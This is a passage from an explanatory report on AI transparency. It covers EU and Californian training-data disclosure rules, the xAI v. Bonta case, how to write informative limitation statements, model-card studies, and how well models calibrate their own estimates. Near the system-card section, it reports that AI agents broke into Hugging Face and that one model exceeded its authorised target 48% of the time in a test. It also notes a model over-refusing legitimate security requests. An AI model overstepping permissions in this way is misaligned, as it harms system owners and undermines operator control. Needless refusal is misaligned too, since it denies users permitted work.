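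OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says it is designed to respect robots.txt and not to get around paywalls. The company dates the crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026. In the field for domain names, it lists only kinds of site: academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals.

OpenAI's answer is hard to reconcile with the Commission's instructions for this field, which set the 10% rule and request domain names, with "example.com" as the model. OpenAI could cite the main text of the notice, where the Commission refers to a summary of the list "in a summarised narrative form", but a footnote to those words repeats the 10% rule and the request for names, and the form has a separate field for kinds of website. The length of the list is a weak justification for omitting the names. A developer that used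 pages from five million domains would have to list 500,000, but the Commission accepts a downloadable file, and the Apertus team had already ranked its top two million sites by amount of text to apply opt-outs. This should be an easy case for the AI Office, which needs only the form and its instructions to see that the names are missing.

Even a full list would have a large gap, because it covers only pages crawled by the developer or on its behalf. Pages from Common Crawl count as a public dataset, so if OpenAI obtained a novelist's website that way, the site need not appear on the list. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries will help rights holders assess how far developers met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. In its summary, OpenAI says it takes steps to apply opt-outs to public web datasets as well, where the signals are available, but the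 novelist has no way to check this.

The remaining answers are more specific. OpenAI did not train the model on conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself, but it may have used conversations from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data and says it also used specialised models, some from third parties, which it doesn't name. It describes what these models were for but not what they were trained on, information the Commission wants disclosed where rights holders need it. Under other sources, OpenAI says experienced professionals created examples of real-world office work. To remove illegal material, it uses keyword rules, classifiers and hash matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. It also consults a US government list of notorious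 piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude.

### What the contract team could learn

Suppose the contract assistant runs on GPT-6 Astra. The team could learn that OpenAI collected the model's newest training data no later than 6 August 2026, so the model can't have learned about a court ruling from that September. The assistant would need a search tool to find it. Legal and government sites are among the main kinds of site OpenAI crawled, and the official EU languages, which include German, have "substantial representation" in the data. This gives the team some reason to expect the model can read German legal text.

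The answer on user data means that if a reviewer pastes a supplier's contract into a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train later models on it unless the reviewer has opted out. The answer concerns individuals, so it doesn't settle what happens to contracts that the assistant sends to OpenAI on the manufacturer's behalf. To find out, the team has to ask the software firm about its agreement with OpenAI.

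But "substantial" could mean half a percent or five percent. The legal sites could be mostly American, and no field shows whether the data include any supply contracts. The team also can't find out whether the training data included the 500 contracts in the software firm's benchmark, though they could well have if the firm took those contracts from public company filings. The professionals who wrote examples of office work may or may not have included contract lawyers.

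The summary also doesn't cover the software firm's changes to the model. A company has to publish a summary of the data it added only if it modified the model heavily enough to count as the provider of a new one. Below that threshold, EU rules don't require anyone to publish a summary of the contracts in the tuning set.

### California's twelve topics

California enacted its law, AB 2013, in September 2024 as section 3111 of the California Civil Code. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who develops a generative AI system that is publicly available to Californians has had to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets online. The law covers both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and military or national security systems that only federal bodies can use.

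*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a newsletter article by Popular AI (2026), notes that the law has no size threshold. The law also counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, and this can include fine-tuning. If the software firm offers its assistant to the public in California, it may therefore have to describe the contracts it used for fine-tuning, which it doesn't have to do in Europe.

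The law lists twelve topics but provides no form. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a single statement of fewer than 300 words for all its systems:

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
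| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright, some are in the public domain |
| Purchase or licensing | No direct answer beyond the mention of partners |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
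| Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | Since about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI touches on nearly every topic, but apart from the dates, most of its answers would be true of almost any large developer. In its EU summary, however, OpenAI named a crawler, a public dataset and three of its own models, most likely because the Commission's form has a separate field for each of these. A form also makes summaries easier to compare, and researchers have already graded five of the EU summaries.

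In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary dates the crawled data from March 2013. Both could be true if OpenAI acquired older pages that somebody else had crawled. But the EU template puts pages from a public archive under a different heading, and OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models, published its statement under the California law on 30 December 2025. According to Popular AI, the statement also names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. It is thus about as general as OpenAI's, even though xAI had sued to block the law the day before publishing and OpenAI had not joined the suit. xAI later told the court that it had published this "high-level, limited disclosure" as a precaution and that it revealed no trade secrets.

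AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a state legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely route for enforcement, and that the state's Department of Justice asked for money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. The court let xAI's case against AB 2013 go ahead because the state has refused to rule out action against the company, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). A company can challenge a law before anyone enforces it only if it faces a credible threat of enforcement.

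### xAI v. Bonta

The defendant, Rob Bonta, is California's attorney general. xAI set out its claims in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) and asked the court to suspend the law during the case.

xAI also argues that its data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, a form of property that loses its value when published. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. As an example, xAI says that most developers train on court websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source of legal data, such as the legal site Justia, may gain an advantage that it would lose once its rivals read about it.

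xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The state dictates the content, and by exempting aviation and defence it favours some purposes over others. Consumers, in xAI's view, care about how a model performs and not about what its developer trained it on, and xAI already publishes test results in its model cards.

Finally, xAI calls the law unconstitutionally vague. It doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", it refers in one place to data used for training and in another to data used in development, and it leaves developers guessing whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". OpenAI's two documents lend this complaint some support. The argument about consumers is weaker. It fits ordinary users fairly well, since those in the Berkeley survey put citations and privacy information ahead of training data, but not the software firm, which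 is also a customer and has the expertise to use a list of sources when choosing between two models.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found the trade-secret claim too abstract, PPC Land reports. xAI argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but it did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts can keep such details confidential if a company hesitates to reveal them in a lawsuit, and xAI itself cited orders that protect training data in other cases.

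The outcome of the speech claim depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a rule that closely fits it, and few laws pass. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Courts apply an even more lenient test to some requirements to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. Bernal chose the intermediate test because the law informs people in the market for AI models about the products on offer.

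The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors, reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use facts about training data, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, since later evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make decisions. This gives developers an odd incentive to disclose less, because the less they put in their summaries, the easier it becomes to argue that summaries don't help anyone.

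Bernal found the vagueness claim less persuasive. xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint, and the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list. He left the question of training data and development data for later.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Popular AI, California replied that the summaries are factual information about a product, that they help people compare systems and see where biases might come from, and that xAI had not identified one specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sided with the state. In its brief, which it summarises in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for a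 relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question because the law's twelve topics are only a minimum. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Judge Bernal has paused the main case until the court rules, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

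The court's reasoning may matter more than its ruling on AB 2013. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's arguments, if accepted, would also call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require disclosures about the safety of the most advanced models. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* adds that xAI could put such laws at risk even if it loses. The court might, for instance, uphold AB 2013 but apply a test that other disclosure laws would fail.

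### Contents and reasons

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even full compliance might not achieve much, because a list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why somebody put it there, and those reasons determine whose data go in and who bears the harm. For example, outsiders don't know how OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers decide which pages to fetch first, and research on crawling has found that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of institutions. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards makes a series of improvised choices look orderly and hides the fact that the developer might have chosen differently.

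The contract assistant's engineer tuned it on American company filings because they were free. A buyer reading a list of the training data would learn about the filings but not the reason for using them, and that reason affects what the buyer can ask for. The manufacturer could offer to pay for German contracts if the firm was saving money, but this might not help if German contracts had made the assistant worse in tests.

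Still, a buyer can act on a list of what the training data contains without knowing why the developer chose it. Contents are also easier to check than motives. Anyone can download and inspect a public dataset once the developer has named it, but people outside the firm can't confirm that an engineer picked the filings for their price.

Whitmer and Rashkovich, lawyers who filed a brief supporting the Californian law, defend it in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) as the equivalent of an ingredient label. They point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. The researchers found it by examining the dataset itself, so the example supports disclosing more than a label would. A label would have helped people find out which other models had been trained on the same data, but only if it named the dataset. In another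 brief for the state, two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers warn that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and leaked benchmark questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Their argument has a similar difficulty, because a statement as general as OpenAI's Californian one conceals these things just as well.

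AB 2013 requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned them. OpenAI answered that the data help its systems understand the world and that processing improves accuracy. More "why" questions would probably get similar answers. Questions about particular decisions might be more informative, such as which languages a quality filter removed most often, or which other data mixtures the developer tried and how they scored. The Apertus team published a comparison of that sort, which reveals more about the team's reasons than a statement of purpose would.

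## What makes a stated limitation informative

Training data are only indirect evidence of how well a system performs. A stated limitation is more direct because it is a published claim that the system performs poorly, or that nobody has tested it, under named conditions. But many stated limitations are too vague to be useful. "The assistant may make mistakes" is true of every AI system on the market, so the contract team can't use it to decide which contracts to read themselves.

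An informative limitation has four parts:

- the condition under which the system fails
- the kind of failure
- how often it happens
- what the user should do about it

The software firm could replace "may make mistakes" with the following statement, whose numbers are invented:

> The assistant fails to mark about one in ten clauses that cap liability in scanned contracts (15 of 150 in our tests), compared with about one in fifty in clean files. Users should therefore search scanned contracts for liability caps themselves, even if the assistant has already marked some.

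Without the condition, the team would have to distrust clean files as much as scans. They also need to know the kind of failure, so they can tell whether to look for clauses the assistant missed or question the ones it marked. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a missed cap can cost the manufacturer a lot of money. The rate helps the team judge whether the extra reading is worth the time, and the advice means the six reviewers don't each have to work out their own response. The condition can also be a setting, for example if the misses occur mainly at low reasoning effort.

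The rate needs a unit and a sample size. If the assistant misses one cap in ten and the misses are independent, it will miss at least one cap in 27% of scanned contracts that have three caps (1 − 0.9³). And 15 misses out of 150 are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 16%, so the firm should publish both numbers and not just the percentage.

### Known failures and other limitations

Lists of limitations tend to mix four kinds of statement. The first is a known failure, such as the missed caps on scans, which somebody counted in a test. The second is an untested condition, such as "We have not tested the assistant on German contracts." It can't include a rate, but it can include advice, such as having a lawyer check the first twenty German contracts in full. The third is a forbidden use, such as "Do not use the assistant to screen job applicants." The fourth is a limit of the tests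 themselves, such as "All our test contracts came from American company filings." It should make readers less sure of every rate the firm has published, including the good ones.

A developer may forbid a use that its system handles well, sometimes for legal reasons. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, draft EU guidance advises developers of multi-purpose systems to exclude high-risk uses consistently from their technical documents, marketing and contracts. Otherwise, their systems fall under the heavier duties for high-risk AI. If the assistant's documentation rules out recruitment, the reason may therefore be legal advice rather than a test result.

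Vague wording can hide which kind of statement is being made. "Not intended for German contracts" could mean that the firm tested some and got bad results, that it never tested any, or that it doesn't want to be liable. A reviewer with an urgent German contract might reasonably try the assistant if it was never tested on them, but not if it was tested and did badly. Listing the four kinds under separate headings would remove most of this ambiguity and take almost no effort.

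### Limitations in model cards

The largest count of published limitations is now old. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. Using keywords to detect the usual sections, they found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. Hugging Face had learned from its own study of users that this section is hard to write, which may be part of why developers leave it out.

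Liang and colleagues also sorted the limitations sections by theme. About 30% discussed limits of the data and 27% limits of the model. Some included a usable condition, such as a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. Others contained only a warning that the model "may not generalize well for all use cases", which adds little to "may make mistakes". Nearly nine in ten limitations sections among the top 100 models contained a disclaimer, compared with 12% overall. One such disclaimer was that the model was not intended for production. Developers of popular models were more likely to write about limitations, but much more likely to include wording that may protect the developer more than it informs the user.

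To find out whether cards affect use, the team wrote detailed ones for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They measured weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and compared them with downloads of 92 similar models whose documentation they left alone. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. For the other 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, as they did in the comparison group, although the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. Each new card added many kinds of information at once, so the study can't show whether the stated limitations contributed to the rise. Downloads are also an odd measure of success, because an honest limitation should sometimes reduce them by sending people to a more suitable model.

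*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) is more recent but covers only 100 Hugging Face cards. Roughly 60% named out-of-scope uses. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in detail. The two studies used different methods, so they don't show whether documentation has improved since 2022. In both, however, a "Limitations" heading was a poor indicator of how much a reader could learn.

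### Limitations in two system cards

The large developers run many more tests, and their system cards contain more specific statements. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results on cybersecurity test cases in Claude Code, the company's coding product. Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refuses more legitimate ones, a failure called over-refusal. This statement identifies the condition and the kind of failure, but it gives neither model's over-refusal rate and includes no advice for a security engineer whose legitimate request is refused.

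On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of what its alignment tests can't establish. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the failures that remain. This statement is useful because it discourages readers from making too much of good results, even though it has no failure rate and couldn't have one.

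One of those good results is on the model's launch page. OpenAI built a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The page gives the condition, the kind of failure and the rate, but no advice.

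A rate of zero is hard to interpret, however, without the number of attempts. If a system fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of no failures is about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000. This figure holds only for tasks like the ones in the test, as OpenAI's caveat implies.

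Anthropic's statement is more useful for choosing a tool for security work, while OpenAI's caveat is more useful for judging how much to trust a whole set of results. Neither would help the contract team work out how often their assistant misses a liability cap, and they would have to get that figure from the software firm.

### What the AI Act requires

EU law comes close to requiring all four parts, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment. Developers of these systems must give deployers instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions have to contain:

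- the level of accuracy that the developer tested and that deployers can expect, including the metrics
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately
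- measures for human oversight

The list doesn't exactly match the four parts. The accuracy figure can be an average for the whole system, and the list doesn't expressly require a separate rate for each circumstance that affects accuracy. The developer of a recruitment tool might write that the tool is 94% accurate and that unusual CV layouts may reduce this. A recruiter would still not know whether accuracy on such CVs falls to 93% or 60%.

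Article 13 also doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley (2026), postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system on the market before the relevant date needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without these instructions. The contract assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so the software firm can use the list as a voluntary checklist.

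AI companies must also provide documentation to firms that build on their general-purpose models. This duty, like the duty to publish a training data summary, began on 2 August 2025. The documentation must give these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The minimum contents, listed on the Commission's *Annex XII* page, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and training data. No item covers known failures or failure rates.

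An AI company could therefore complete every item in Annex XII and still leave the software firm unaware that the model reads scans badly. The firm could argue that it lacks the "good understanding" Article 53 requires, since the annex is only a minimum, but it would have to discover the problem first. The duty also lets the AI company protect trade secrets and exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risks. The AI company owes this information to the software firm, not to the public, so the six reviewers may never see it.

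### Disclaimers in medical answers

A system can also warn its users in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models do this in answers to medical questions. They defined a disclaimer as an explicit statement that the model isn't a licensed professional and that its answer can't replace medical advice. In early 2025 they put 500 questions, based on what patients commonly search for online, to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times.

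| Release year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers at all.

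Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and their results look very different. They put 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended consulting a medical professional, and the advice was stronger for more urgent cases. Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers in the earlier study, recommended a doctor explicitly or urgently in 89% of its answers. But the questions also differed, because Reis and colleagues kept only queries from people with undiagnosed symptoms, who are the most obvious candidates for a referral.

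A shift from disclaimers to referrals may be an improvement by the four-part standard. "I am not a doctor" has none of the parts. "See a doctor if the pain gets worse" has a condition and an action, although the condition concerns the patient's illness, not the model's errors. Missing disclaimers in answers about images may be more worrying. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that, for low back pain, disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to text questions but in only 14 of 50 answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every text answer but in none of their answers to questions with images.

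Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. A disclaimer that appears in every answer couldn't help a patient tell good answers from bad ones. Adapting it to the severity of the illness would show the patient how much harm a mistake could do, but not how likely a mistake is. To convey that likelihood, the system would have to estimate its chance of being wrong.

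### Whether models can predict their own failures

A model's estimate of its own reliability is a separate source of information from the developer's tests, and it needs testing too. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose the assistant attaches a confidence to each clause it classifies, and the software firm checks 200 of them. The numbers are again invented:

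| Stated confidence | Clauses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 |

The assistant is overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups. The firm can correct this fairly easily by displaying 80% when the assistant reports 90%, and 50% when it reports 60%.

Besides calibration, the reviewers need discrimination, which means that correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. If the assistant reported 65% confidence for every clause, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 130 of the 200 answers are correct, but the reviewers couldn't tell which clauses to check. Researchers measure discrimination by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The assistant in the table scores 0.66, and correcting its overconfidence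 wouldn't change that, since the answers would still be ranked in the same order by confidence.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family. Barkan and colleagues also offered the models a series of jobs that earned $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure, with success and failure equally likely. The models' decisions were reasonable given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. After seeing their own failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 turned down more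 work and made more money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 100 harder tasks that required changes to several code files. One copy of a model wrote each solution, and another copy reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Discrimination |
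|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The discrimination scores are all close to chance, so a high estimate from these reviewers gave little reason to skip checking the code. Models' estimates from before a solution existed discriminated slightly better, though with 100 tasks the difference could be luck. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing model's estimate.

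Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, improved calibration. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, which a simple correction afterwards could have achieved. For the other two models, it lowered confidence more on bad solutions, which is more useful, but this effect was not statistically significant.

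Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) describes earlier work that trained models with a penalty called the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). A model that fails after stating 90% gets a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 if it stated 50%. The average penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of success, so training discourages both overconfidence and underconfidence. That work dealt with single answers, while the October paper addresses the harder case of an agent that has to predict the outcome of a long task.

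The software firm could ask the assistant for a confidence figure, but it should compare the figure with results on its own contracts before showing it to anyone. The probability that the assistant has found every liability cap in a contract would be more useful than its confidence in the clauses it has marked, which doesn't cover the ones it missed. The firm can check that probability against its benchmark.

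### Failures nobody has found

Developers can fairly object that they can't list failures they haven't found. People use a general-purpose model for more tasks than any company could test, and users will give even the contract assistant clauses that its developers didn't anticipate. Article 13 makes some allowance for this by covering only known or foreseeable circumstances.

But a duty to list only known failures would reward developers for not looking for them. A firm that tests its product on scans has to admit that it misses one cap in ten, while a rival that skipped the test can publish a shorter list and look better. Requiring developers to list untested conditions as well would remove most of this advantage, and they could do so without further testing because they know what they tested. If all 500 contracts in the benchmark are in English, the software firm can say so in one line,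 and if it sells to German manufacturers, it can hardly claim that German contracts were unforeseeable.

Customers can also look for failures themselves. In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) gave 23 designers the documentation for a text-summarising model and 20 examples of its inputs and outputs, then asked them to design a product feature around it. The documentation helped but left significant gaps, and they concluded that designers need to be able to probe a model as well as read about it. The contract team could do this by running twenty old contracts with known problems through the assistant before they rely on it. This would catch gross failures on their own kind of contract. It wouldn't rule out rarer ones, since a system that gets one contract in seven wrong has almost a 5% chance of making no mistakes on twenty.

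Some failures appear only in daily use. If a reviewer notices that the assistant overlooks liability caps in footnotes, the software firm can test for the problem, measure how often it happens and warn its other customers. For that, the reviewer needs an easy way to report the problem, and someone at the firm has to be responsible for updating the list of limitations.

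## How settings change an AI system's results

An error rate applies only to the configuration tested. If the software firm lowers the contract assistant's reasoning effort to save money, the error rate it published may no longer be accurate.

Results may change because of random variation, a systematic shift or an intended trade-off. Random variation is a difference in results between runs of the same configuration, as when the assistant marks clause 14 on Monday and misses it in the same file on Tuesday. A systematic shift is a change in the average result caused by changing a setting. An intended trade-off is a systematic shift that someone accepts in return for something else, such as a lower bill. Averaging over many runs reduces random variation but not a systematic shift.

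### How temperature works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

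p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. At *T* = 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation, so the top token's lead grows.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
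|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. Researchers call this greedy decoding.

Suppose the three tokens are the assistant's options for a clause: "mark", "skip" and "unsure". The assistant marks the clause in about two runs out of three at *T* = 1, in 87% of runs at *T* = 0.5, and in every run at zero. Lowering the temperature therefore helps if the clause should be marked. But if "skip" has the highest score for such a clause, a lower temperature makes the assistant miss it more consistently. Over a whole benchmark, the gains and losses can cancel out.

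Raising the temperature barely changed one model's score on *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 professional tasks. In 750 of them, the model has to call a tool, such as a case-law search, and use what the tool returns. Soni ran every model at temperature zero, then reran QwQ-32B at a higher temperature, which the paper doesn't specify. Its score on those 750 tasks went from 75.47% to 75.60%, a difference of one task. Answers in which the model got stuck repeating itself fell from 34 to 22 per 1,000, perhaps because a model that always picks the most likely token can't get out of a loop. The check covers only one model, and the scores could also be this close if many tasks went from right to wrong while about as many went from wrong to right.

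In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 14 models 160 short logic problems at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and found that temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. But they took a single answer at temperature 0 and a majority vote of up to ten answers at the higher temperatures, and voting removes much of the variation that temperature adds. For example, if the assistant marks a clause in 67% of single runs, a majority of nine runs will mark it about 85% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about a product that answers only once.

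### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so identical requests should get identical answers. Often they don't, and the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example with three numbers:

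- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change a number as large as 10²⁰, so rounding removes it. In the second, the large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. The rounding errors inside a language model are usually far smaller, but the model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

The programs that produce a model's answers generally add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the batch stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. This doesn't fit a popular explanation of why the order would differ between two identical requests, which is that the processor does many additions in parallel and combines the partial results in whatever order they finish.

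A batch is the group of requests that a server handles together, and its size depends on how many people are using the service. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding. The assistant's scores for clause 14 can therefore depend on how busy the AI company's server is, although no text passes from one customer to another.

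Most of these differences have no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so differences between responses don't necessarily mean that some are worse.

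The lab then rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition stays the same at any batch size. After that, all 1,000 texts were identical. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for running models.

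Identical answers would help the software firm find faults, though the answers could all be wrong. If a reviewer reported that the assistant had overlooked a cap, the firm could reproduce the failure exactly. If it then changed a setting, it would know that any new answer came from the change.

Rounding is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, an answer of 100 tokens would differ about 1% of the time, and a chain of reasoning with 10,000 tokens would differ 63% of the time (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that reasoning models were especially sensitive to the batch size and to the number and version of the graphics processors. With greedy decoding and bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three decimal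 digits, the accuracy of one small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

### How much identical runs differ

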